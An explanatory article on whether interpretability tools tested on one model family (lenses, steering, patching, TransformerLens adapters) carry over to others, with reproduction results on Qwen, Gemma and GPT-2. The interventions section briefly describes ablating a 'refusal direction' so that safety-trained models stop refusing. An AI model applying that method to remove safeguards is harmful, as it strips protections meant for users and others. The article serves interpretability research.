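# Testing interpretability tools on one model family and claiming they work on others

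## What lens and intervention tools assume about a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its output. Researchers who apply it to language models use two main kinds of tool. A lens turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, into a ranked list of words. An intervention tool changes some of those numbers while the model runs so that researchers can see how the output changes. Both need access to the model's internals, so most of this work uses models whose weights anyone can download. Much of it begins on a single model family, meaning the models that one developer releases under one name, such as Qwen or Gemma. Tool developers then often describe their tool as working on most open models.

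Nearly all open language models are transformers and closely resemble one another, which is the argument for claiming that a tool tested on one family works on others. But a lens or an intervention depends on details of the computation that can differ between models despite this resemblance.

### From text to the next token

A decoder transformer, the usual kind of language model, starts with a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens need not be words, and each model splits text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

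An embedding matrix then maps each token to a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. That vector is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a modest-sized chat model, the residual stream has 3,584 entries and passes through 28 layers.

Each layer has two blocks. In the attention block, several "heads" compute weights over the current and earlier positions (never later ones), form a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and add the result to the stream. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. With h_l for the residual stream after layer l, and m_l for its value between the two blocks:

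m_l = h_(l−1) + Attention(norm(h_(l−1)))

h_l = m_l + MLP(norm(m_l))

The formulas leave out the vectors from earlier positions that attention also uses. The function norm rescales a vector to keep training stable. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Early transformers normalized after each block, but modern ones normalize before it, so their stream changes only by addition from the first layer to the last.

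After the last layer, L, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U, which yields one score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))

The model predicts the next token at every position. To generate text, it picks a token to follow the last position, appends it to the input and runs again.

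### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried out this final step too early, on GPT-2, and described the result in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The method, the logit lens, applies the model's own last operations to an intermediate layer:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

The logit lens needs no training. On GPT-2, it sometimes produced nonsense from the first layers, then words of the right part of speech from later layers, and good guesses from layers after that. Partway through a sentence about GPT-3, after "an aut", it produced "oreceptor" from the middle layers and "oregressive" from the final ones.

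Every layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector h_L equals h_l plus the sum of everything the later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting that sum to zero. The lens is therefore informative only if h_l already has roughly the form of a final vector. This condition could fail in two ways.

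The unembedding matrix fits vectors in the coordinates of the last layer, but earlier layers could use different ones. *interpreting GPT* describes a model that would defeat the method because it performs exactly GPT-2's computation, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. No information would be lost and the output would be identical, but the intermediate readouts would be meaningless. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. A layer that adds to its input can most easily leave the coordinates alone, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are tendencies of training rather than guarantees, so a model with a familiar architecture may still change coordinates between layers.

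The later layers could also add a vector whose average is not zero. Because h_l lacks this contribution, the lens would give the unembedding a kind of input that it never received in training. Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting bias by comparing the lens's average distribution over tokens with the model's own. The gap was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes.

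The logit lens failed on several models early in its history. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their remedy, the tuned lens, uses a matrix A_l and a vector b_l, trained for each layer so that softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)) comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, multiplies h_l by a matrix averaged from the model's own derivatives. Both corrections are computed from one particular set of weights.

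A sensible lens readout does not show whether the model uses the information in it. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, and information the model does rely on may never reach the top of the list. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activation.

### Three interventions

The simplest change is to add a vector:

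h_l ← h_l + αv

Here v is a steering vector, a direction meant to push the model towards some behaviour or concept, and the number α sets how strongly it pushes. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which subtracting a multiple of a "sentiment" direction was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. If x is the prompt now running and x′ a different prompt, then

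h_l(x) ← h_l(x′)

at a chosen position. Lincroft and colleagues show this with landmarks. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In a separate run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower". Copying that one activation into the Colosseum run, at the same layer, changes the answer to "Paris".

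The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment tests. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version would locate where the model stores the language, while pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre would locate where it handles the landmark. The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary. If an answer needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would wrongly dismiss A.

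Projecting a direction out removes whatever part of the activation lies along it. For a direction u of length one,

h_l ← h_l − (u · h_l)u

The best-known use, which Ferrando and colleagues also describe, concerns a "refusal direction": the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Projecting it out of every component's output made safety-trained models stop refusing. Researchers call this ablation, a word they also use for overwriting an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching to those two because it allows more precise comparisons and tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces. They also warn that when one attention head stops working, another can take over (in one study it made up for about 0.7 of the loss), which makes the first look less important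 than it was.

All three formulas assume that the software writes to the intended place and that later layers use the new value. They also depend on properties of the particular model. A direction v or u is defined in the coordinates of the model it came from, but using it in another model causes no error if the number of dimensions matches. A strength α that has a mild effect in a model whose residual vectors have large norms may swamp the activation in a model where the norms are small. Patching requires corresponding positions, and the same position number can refer to a different fragment of "Colosseum" under a different tokenizer.

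### Family, architecture, checkpoint

A claim that a tool "works on Qwen" could be about the Qwen model family, an architecture or a checkpoint. Models that share the Qwen name don't necessarily perform the same computations.

A model's architecture is the computation it performs, apart from the values of its weights. Qwen's model card for Qwen2.5-7B lists the main parts of its architecture as rotary position embeddings, a gated MLP called SwiGLU, RMSNorm, and bias terms in attention. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the standard software for loading open models, this architecture is named qwen2, even though the model is a Qwen2.5.

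A checkpoint is one exact set of trained weights together with its configuration and tokenizer. Qwen2.5-7B is a checkpoint, a base model with 7.61 billion parameters that Qwen does not recommend for conversation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is another checkpoint with the same architecture but different weights. Hugging Face's guide *Loading models* defines architecture and checkpoint much as above, and notes that "model" can mean either.

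### What a successful load leaves out

The same guide describes loading a checkpoint as building the architecture from a configuration file with random weights, then replacing those with the trained weights. A failed load is hard to miss. For example, versions of the library before 4.37.0 do not support the qwen2 architecture and stop with an error. A completed load shows that the software supports the architecture and had weights to fill it with. But no text has gone through the model yet, and no hook (code attached to a point inside the model) has read or changed an activation there.

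An end-to-end test runs from loading the checkpoint to the tool's final result. For the Colosseum example, it would tokenize the two prompts and check which positions correspond, compare the logits with those of the untouched model, capture and decode the layer-20 activation, copy it from one prompt's run to the other's, and measure how far the probability of "Paris" rises. It would also include a matched control, an intervention of the same size in a random or unrelated direction, because a large enough disturbance can stop the model from predicting "Rome" even if it has nothing to do with Paris.

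### Five validation levels

A claim that a tool works on a given checkpoint can have any of five strengths, in rising order.

1. The tool runs without an error. It may do so and still compute something slightly different from the original model, since software that rewrites each architecture by hand, as TransformerLens does, can introduce numerical mismatches, a risk that Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, sets out in presenting a rival library.
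2. The outputs match those of the original implementation within numerical error, which is called parity. A hook that only reads will leave the outputs intact wherever it sits, so a tool can have perfect parity while it collects the MLP's output in place of the residual stream; in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both have 3,584 entries, and the logit lens will turn either into tokens.
3. The tool reads and writes the intended activation. On BLOOM the logit lens can decode the right vector and still return little more than the input token.
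4. The readout is informative beyond simple baselines, such as repeating the input or listing common words. Even then a lens may rank "Paris" highly at a layer where changing the activation has no effect on the answer.
5. The intervention has the claimed effect, and the effect is specific to it, so that matched controls do not produce the same change.

A tool need not pass every level to reach the next. The fourth level doesn't apply to steering tools, because they have no readout, and a steering vector may well work in a model where the logit lens returns nonsense. Passing the fifth level also proves only a limited amount, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts the experiment used.

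People use "compatible" for all five levels. Dumas, for example, says that passing nnterp's automatic tests shows a model's "compatibility". These tests check that activations have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to one, that skipping layers preserves causality and that interventions affect the output. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness. They establish the first level and some of the third, but they are very weak evidence for the fifth, since adding a random vector would normally affect the output too.

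## The Jacobian lens on Qwen, Gemma and GPT-2

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens because the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several other model families. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a different approach to the same problem, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Independent testers have since tried it on Qwen, Gemma and GPT-2, and the results differed between families.

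### How the lens works

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer l and position t. The later layers carry the change forward, so the final vectors at position t and at later positions t′ also move a little. For a small enough δ, the movement is close to

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) δ

The matrix in brackets has one row for each entry of the final vector and one column for each entry of h_l. It differs from prompt to prompt, because the same concept can serve different purposes in different texts. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know what an activation generally disposes the model to say, so they averaged the matrix over many prompts, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

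J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

The readout multiplies an activation by this average and then applies the model's own last operations:

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has one matrix per layer, but that matrix isn't trained to match the model's predictions, and there is no bias vector. A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole activation by it, so each model needs a test of whether the result is meaningful.

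Fitting a lens takes one backward pass through the model for each entry of the final vector. Each pass yields one row of every layer's matrix. Anthropic fits its lenses by averaging across 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each.

The lens can also write. Each row of W_U J_l is a direction that belongs to one token, so there is a vector v_F for "France" and a vector v_C for "China". To swap the two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues compute the activation's coordinates c_F and c_C along these vectors and exchange them. Written out, the edit is

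h_l ← h_l + (c_F − c_C)(v_C − v_F)

and it leaves everything orthogonal to the two vectors alone. If later layers use the "France" vector as a general-purpose record of the country, then one edit should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together.

### What Anthropic tested

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses. These models all belong to one family, and outsiders cannot download their weights.

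On these models the lens did well at finding intermediate steps, which was its developers' aim. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, and checked whether each lens ranked it near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Swapping countries made the expected answer the model's first choice in 42 of 48 trials. The same procedure with number words failed in all 48 trials, so even within one model family the lens suits some concepts much better than others.

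The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as a virtue. The tuned lens was the best predictor, but it tended to skip the intermediate steps and show the eventual answer from early layers onwards. On one multi-step prompt whose answer was "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color" and "Mars" first.

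The paper does not claim that all of this holds for other models. Gurnee and colleagues list the effects of size and architecture among their open questions, and leave open whether smaller models have the same structure at all. The README for *jacobian-lens*, the code Anthropic released with the paper for fitting lenses to open models, makes a broader claim. It uses Qwen for its examples and says that other Hugging Face decoders "adapt cleanly", but does not list the models or results behind that statement. It also says that about 100 prompts are usable because quality saturates quickly. The paper's evidence for this is a sweep on Sonnet 4.5, where ten prompts were enough to beat both rival lenses.

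People have also run the method on models other than Qwen. Anthropic worked with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, on a public demonstration with open-weight models. Days after the launch, Neuronpedia (2026) announced support for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, ten of them added since then. Another project, *jspace-lenses*, distributes a lens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its developers fitted the lens with their own code, using random projections to estimate the matrix. By itself, the existence of such a lens establishes only the first validation level.

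Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His replication is part of the invited reviews by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts the paper's key claims and expects the lens to be useful in practice, for example for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour, but limited.

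### A reproduction on Qwen and Gemma

*JLence* is an independent reproduction of the Jacobian lens on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. Its code was written from scratch using a description in a blog post by Nikolenko, not Anthropic's repository, so it is unlikely to share bugs with the original. This makes it a fairly good test of the method.

The author first checked the implementation. The logit lens must give exactly the model's own logits when applied to the final layer, and the largest difference was zero on all four models. This check is useful because the two families compute logits from the final layer differently. Gemma 2 scales its normalized vector by one plus a learned weight, and passes its logits through 30·tanh(x/30), which keeps them between −30 and 30. Code written only for Qwen would not need the tanh step. Omitting it for Gemma 2 would change the tokens'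 probabilities but not their ranking, since tanh is an increasing function.

When the identity matrix replaced J_l, the Jacobian lens matched the logit lens, again with a difference of zero. Another check used the last layer, where the correct average is known. No computation remains there, so the derivative is the identity when t′ = t and zero otherwise. A sequence of S tokens has S(S+1)/2 pairs with t′ ≥ t, and t′ = t in S of them. The average must therefore have 2/(S+1) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it did.

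These exact checks reveal little about the matrices for the middle layers. For those, the author shifted the activation by a small step ε in one direction and, separately, in the opposite direction, divided the difference between the outcomes by 2ε, and compared the result with the computed derivative. The two agreed to within 0.5 to 2.1 percent, but Gemma-2-9b reached this only with a step of 0.1. Its error was 7 percent at the default step of 0.01 and 33 percent at 0.001. The error grows because a smaller step brings the two outcomes closer together, and subtracting large, nearly equal numbers in 32-bit arithmetic destroys most of the significant digits.

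*JLence* attributes the problem to model size, because larger models have larger activations. Size may not be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B is not much smaller than Gemma-2-9b, has residual vectors with the same number of dimensions, and needed no such adjustment. The failure would have affected more than the check, because the reproduction uses the same finite-difference shortcut to produce some of its readouts. If a developer had fixed the step at 0.01 after testing on Qwen, Gemma-2-9b users would have received a less accurate lens with no error message.

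The next test used a two-step question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The table gives the rank of "Paris" among all tokens in the vocabulary, where 0 is the top rank.

| Model | Rank of "Paris" in the Jacobian lens | Logit lens uninformative until |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 in layers 7–13 | about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 in layers 8–10 | about layer 22 |
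| Gemma-2-2b | about 89 in layers 7–8 | about layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0 by layer 25 | layer 31 |

The Jacobian lens finds the answer earlier in all four models, which is decent evidence that the basic readout carries over from Qwen to Gemma, but weaker evidence that the lens shows the steps of the reasoning. "Paris" is the model's output, and Gurnee and colleagues criticize the tuned lens for naming the output early. The Eiffel Tower is also so closely tied to Paris that a model could produce "Paris" without using "France" as an intermediate step. The rank of "France" is better evidence of intermediate steps, though it comes from only one prompt. "France" ranked first at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, just before "Paris" rose, and on Gemma-2-9b it stayed in the top three from layer 25 to layer 40.

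A broader comparison measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction, and the better lens varied by model and layer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens tied with or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens led in the middle layers, with 10.7 percent agreement against 2.7 percent at layer 19. It also led in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b, but the logit lens overtook it in the late layers. The Jacobian lens therefore led in part of the network on two of these models, although it had come last at the same task on Claude.

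### The swap and the Germany control

The France-to-China swap worked on both families. In each model, the author edited a band of middle layers and asked about the capital, language, continent and currency. Qwen2.5-7B put a probability of 0.88 on Europe before the swap and 0.90 on Asia after it. Gemma-2-9b-it, the instruction-tuned version, gave the clearest overall result. Its answer for the capital changed from "Paris" (0.45) to "Beijing" (0.42), its answer for the language changed from "French" (0.63) to "Mandarin" (0.64), and its answer for the continent became Asia (0.96).

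The control experiment changes how to read these results, which on their own suggest that the intervention works on both families, and best on Gemma. It applies the same France-to-China edit to a question about Germany's capital. If the edit is specific to France, the answer should still be Berlin.

The control, in which the edit should leave Germany's capital unchanged, failed on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. It held on Qwen2.5-7B, where "Beijing" had a probability of only about 0.005. It failed outright on Gemma-2-9b-it, where "Berlin" had a probability of 0.58 before the edit and "Beijing" had 0.72 after it. That was higher than the probability the edit gave "Beijing" as France's capital.

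The formula for the swap shows how this can happen. The size of the edit is c_F − c_C, the activation's France coordinate minus its China coordinate. This should be near zero for a prompt about Germany. But if a model represents European countries with similar directions, an activation for Germany also has a sizeable France coordinate, and the edit turns it into one for China. *JLence* similarly concludes that on Gemma the edit in effect replaces a European country with China. Before running any intervention, a tester could check for this problem by measuring c_F − c_C on prompts about Germany.

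Testing only Qwen would have led to a wrong conclusion about the next model tried, which is larger than either Qwen model. On Qwen, the control fails at 1.5 billion parameters and holds at 7 billion. The natural reading is that small models have blurred country directions, larger ones have separate directions, and the swap is safe to use from about 7 billion parameters upwards. Nikolenko's post had reported the same pattern, so this conclusion would also have had a replication to support it.

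The Gemma result refutes the simple rule that bigger models give cleaner controls, but it does not establish what rule holds instead. Only three models have a control result, and no comparison changes the family while holding the size fixed. Gemma-2-2b would help to separate the two, but it has no reported control. The intervention also differed slightly between families. The edited band covered layers 9 to 19 in the Qwen models and layers 14 to 29 in Gemma-2-9b-it, which is a similar share of the network but 16 edits instead of 11. A gentler swap on Gemma might still move France and leave Germany unchanged. For now, the family, the size or the strength of the edit could explain the result. Running the control on Gemma-2-2b and on a larger Qwen, at several strengths, would do much to separate these explanations.

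One of the paper's main findings failed to reproduce on either family. In Claude, swapping "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage changed its answer about which language the passage was in, but the model still continued the text in Spanish when asked. In the reproduction, the continuation switched to French as well, and on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma the share that stayed in Spanish fell from 100 to 24 percent. The author also removed the lens's main directions from Gemma-2-9b-it, which lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 percent. Removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 31.8 percent, so the drop gives little support to the paper's account.

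The author's explanation is that this selectivity appears only in much larger models. That may be right, but the method differed too. Gurnee and colleagues choose a new set of directions to remove for each activation, while the Gemma experiment removed the same 40 directions every time. Memory limits also forced the author to fit the lens on less data. The published command for that experiment averages the Jacobian over 128 tokens in total, against 128,000 in the paper. The failure is reason enough not to claim selectivity for Qwen or Gemma, but given these differences it is not strong evidence that the models lack it.

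### GPT-2, where the logit lens wins

A self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own predicted token, over 60 prompts not used for fitting. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and, by the tester's count, at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer, the write-up gives a rank of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, which if anything favours the logit lens. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens had median ranks in the thousands, while the logit lens was never worse than 43.

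The code passed its checks, so a faulty implementation is probably not the explanation. With the identity matrix, the output was identical to the logit lens. After the tester switched to 64-bit arithmetic, the computed derivatives matched direct measurement to within about one part in a million. The switch was needed because GPT-2's late layers have such large activations that 32-bit arithmetic ran into the same cancellation problem as on Gemma-2-9b.

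Too little data was the next suspect, since the first lens used only 30 sequences. Refitting it on 150 changed almost nothing.

The tester then looked into token frequency, which can distort any comparison of this kind. With γ for the learned scale in GPT-2's final LayerNorm and β for the learned shift, the logits are

W_U(γ ⊙ x̂) + W_U β

where x̂ is the standardized vector and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The second term is the same whatever the activation contains. On a sample of 300,000 tokens, the tester found that this constant had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. A lens that extracted nothing at all would therefore still rank common tokens highly, and because common tokens are often the right prediction, it would get a respectable score.

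Subtracting the constant made both lenses look far worse: at layer 0, the logit lens fell from rank 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better at every layer, so frequency does not explain its lead. But the size of the drop shows that a good rank in an early layer may mean little. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 use RMSNorm, which has no shift and so produces no such constant. A correction developed on GPT-2 would therefore have nothing to subtract in those models, though frequency could still affect the ranks through the activations themselves.

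Gurnee and colleagues found a related effect in the tuned lens. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, its matrix did almost nothing, and its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from its bias vector. At those depths, the tuned lens was in effect making better predictions without using the activation. This complicates the earlier view of the tuned lens as the fix for models where the logit lens failed, because a lens can get better at predicting the output without revealing any more about what the layer contains.

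The GPT-2 experiment also produced a false success. To check whether the matrix contained a cleaner structure, the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of its entries, and the Jacobian lens then won at 7 of 11 layers. But when the tester read the output, the top five tokens were always filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ever came first across all 60 prompts. The remaining entries came from two dimensions in which GPT-2 is known to have abnormally large activations. The sparse lens had stopped responding to the text and was guessing common tokens, which improved its ranks.

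Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful gain on Claude from leaving the first few tokens of each sequence out of the average used to fit the lens. On GPT-2 small, however, leaving out the first 16 positions improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. This is probably because GPT-2's unusually large activations at the start of a text distort the fitted average. The Jacobian lens still lost the comparison at all 11 layers, but the ranks had not levelled off by the last setting, so the tester may not have found the best lens for GPT-2.

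The experiment has clear limits. The models are tiny by current standards, and the tester fitted the lens on at most 150 sequences, where the paper used 1,000, and relied on AI to write the code. The logit lens was already known to do well on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens had less to correct there. The Jacobian lens also came last on Claude by the experiment's main measure, agreement with the next token, so a poor score on it is weak evidence about whether the lens can find intermediate steps.

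In a second test, which is harder to dismiss, the tester scored both lenses on tokens one to five places later. The Jacobian lens should have an advantage there because its average includes effects on later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, a factor of several thousand in probability. In GPT-2 medium the deficit was smaller at every distance, growing from about 5 nats for the nearest token to about 7.3 for the farthest. The tester concluded from that growth that scale makes matters worse, but if two models of one family show any trend with size, it is a narrowing gap.

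This would fit with Qwen, where the Jacobian lens matched or trailed the logit lens in the middle of the 1.5-billion-parameter model but beat it in the 7-billion one. It would fit equally well with GPT-2 being a different kind of model, with a different normalization and extreme activations at the start of a text. Testing the larger GPT-2 models, which go up to 1.5 billion parameters, would allow a comparison with Qwen at about the same size. It would also allow a fairer test of intermediate steps, because a lens can find "spider" only in a model that works it out on the way to the answer.

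## TransformerLens and the difference between supported and verified models

The people who tried the Jacobian lens on Qwen, Gemma and GPT-2 each worked with a handful of models and could check every one, but the developers of a general-purpose library have too many models to do that. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created and which now includes a Jacobian lens, loads a language model and lets researchers read or change the activations inside it. Its developers claim in the README that it supports more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families. They have tested only a small share of these, and they have recorded what went wrong when they added new families.

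### From rewriting models to wrapping them

Before version 3.0, TransformerLens ran models in its own transformer class, HookedTransformer. To add an architecture, a contributor wrote its computation into that class and converted the trained weights to fit. Every model then had the same parts under the same names, so an experiment written for GPT-2 could also run on Llama. But researchers were studying a copy of the model that could differ from the original, a risk Dumas describes. TransformerLens' *Releases* page records that version 2.8.1 corrected a constant in the position encoding of Llama 3.1. Version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's position encoding again.

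In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) explains why the maintainers abandoned this design. Each new architecture took so much work that the library lagged behind the field, and any difference from Hugging Face's version was a potential bug. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families, and version 3.0, released in April 2026, covers 48 architectures.

The new class, TransformerBridge, loads the model with Hugging Face's own code and wraps it in a uniform interface. An architecture adapter connects the model to the interface. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, each adapter defines configuration settings, a map from the library's names to the parts of the Hugging Face model, and rules for reshaping weights. TransformerBridge uses the same adapter for every checkpoint of an architecture.

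The redesign also changed the numbers that researchers get by default. HookedTransformer altered the weights on loading, partly through a step known as folding. With x̂ for a norm's standardized vector and γ for its learned scale, the next matrix W receives γ ⊙ x̂. Since

W(γ ⊙ x̂) = (W · diag(γ)) x̂

the library can move γ into W and leave the norm without a scale. The model's output stays the same, but a hook on the norm returns x̂ where it would otherwise return γ ⊙ x̂. HookedTransformer also subtracted the mean from everything that the blocks write to the residual stream. This is harmless only if whatever reads the stream subtracts the mean anyway, as LayerNorm does and RMSNorm does not.

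The bridge doesn't change the weights unless the user turns on compatibility mode, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. An old notebook that loads its model through the bridge without this mode will still run, and its old hook names will still work, but some hooks will return different values. The old class is still available, but contributors have had to turn off its acceptance tests, so changes to it get little testing.

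Wrapping removes less of the old risk of differing from the original model than the announcement suggests. The bridge can hook anything that Hugging Face's code defines as a separate module, but attention scores exist only partway through a function, so the bridge often recomputes attention with its own code to expose them. The developers call this a reconstruction, and it can differ from the original just as HookedTransformer could. For architectures with unusual attention, some adapters leave the attention computation to Hugging Face and hook only the matrices around it.

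### How a checkpoint gets onto the list

A script searches Hugging Face's website and reads the first architecture name in each model's configuration. If an adapter exists with exactly that name, the script adds the model to the list of supported models. TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper* explains that the script normally skips models with fewer than 500 downloads and drops quantized versions, which store their weights at reduced precision. The script uses metadata and never loads the model, so being on the list doesn't show that a model has passed even the first validation level. Listing a model is a prediction that its checkpoint will work because others with the same architecture name do.

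Matching by name can also exclude models that would work. Some checkpoints of MPT, an older model family, list their architecture as "MPTForCausalLM" and others as "MptForCausalLM". The library recognized only "MPTForCausalLM", so checkpoints with the other spelling failed to load, although the registry already listed 11 MPT models as verified. The existing test didn't catch this because it built the model directly in code without looking up the name.

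Pull request 1542 added adapters for dozens of architectures to TransformerLens. Its commit messages list Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as co-author. According to these messages, TransformerLens supported 15,585 models in July 2026, of which 1,109, or about 7 percent, were verified. One scrape had just added 2,333 models to the supported list. The developers then tried to verify 67 more models and succeeded with 46. Later commits mention further rounds of verification, so the number of verified models is probably somewhat higher now.

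### What verification tests

Verification is a separate program with four main phases, each of which gives a score from 0 to 100.

1. **Forward parity** compares the bridge's output with that of the original model, both for the whole model and for its components one at a time.
2. **Hooks and gradients** checks that hooks fire and that gradients pass through them.
3. **Weight processing** checks that steps such as folding leave the model's output unchanged.
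4. **Text quality** has the model write English text, which GPT-2 then scores.

Forward parity corresponds to the second validation level. The hook phase covers part of the third, but a hook can fire without giving the activation a researcher expects. Marian and M2M100, two families of translation models, both multiply their token embeddings by √d, where d is the number of entries in each embedding. The embedding hook captures the vector before this multiplication in Marian and after it in M2M100. Both adapters pass, but with 1,024 entries, a steering vector added at that hook would have 32 times as much effect in Marian as in M2M100.

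A model can be verified without a perfect score. The registry counts MPT models as verified even though a long-standing limitation prevents some of their hooks from firing.

The score for weight processing was less reliable than it looked. Checkpoints of GLM-4 and StarCoder2 had scored 100, but a code review raised doubts about their adapters, so the developers tested them with compatibility mode switched on. GLM-4 crashed, and StarCoder2's log-probabilities were off by 0.032, just above the permitted error. The verification program had missed both faults because the only checks that switch on compatibility mode use HookedTransformer as their reference, and the developers had run the program without that reference.

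Text quality is the least informative of the four scores. A tiny Mistral 3 checkpoint with random weights scored 97, the same as NVIDIA's trained Minitron-4B-Base. M2M100 scored 38.6 even though the bridge generated the same tokens as the original model, because the test doesn't give it a language to translate into. A BART summarization model went from 67.0 to 78.7 between two runs, which the developers attribute to randomness in the generated text.

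None of the phases tests the fourth or fifth level, because these levels concern a particular lens or intervention. The developers later added a test of this kind for their Jacobian lens, which is in the TransformerLens repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. The test measures kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate a distribution, and checks that it rises in a certain band of layers. The logit lens, run through the same code, serves as a control, and GPT-2 small, which should not show the pattern, is the negative control. The test compares each model's kurtosis with that of its own early layers because measurements on several families had shown that absolute kurtosis values were a poor standard.

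### Tiny stand-ins for large models

For many large models, the only verified checkpoint of the same architecture is a tiny one with random weights. Pull request 1542 registered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, GLM-4.7-Flash, Seed-OSS-36B and the MiniMax-M2 models as unverified after a miniature of each architecture had passed verification. The full models needed too much memory to test. According to TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models` module, the parity phase holds two copies of the model at once, so a model with 35 billion parameters would need about 280 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. The developers could test models of up to roughly 10 billion parameters.

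A miniature still provides useful evidence because it runs the same code as the full model, so testing it will reveal a missing component or a matrix with the wrong shape. Some miniatures have exposed faults that did not show up with ordinary checkpoints. The one for Seed-OSS had dropout set to 0.1, which means the model randomly zeroes a tenth of certain values during training. Its output changed from run to run, which led the developers to a bug that had left all the bridge's components permanently in training mode. The bug could affect any architecture whose configuration used dropout.

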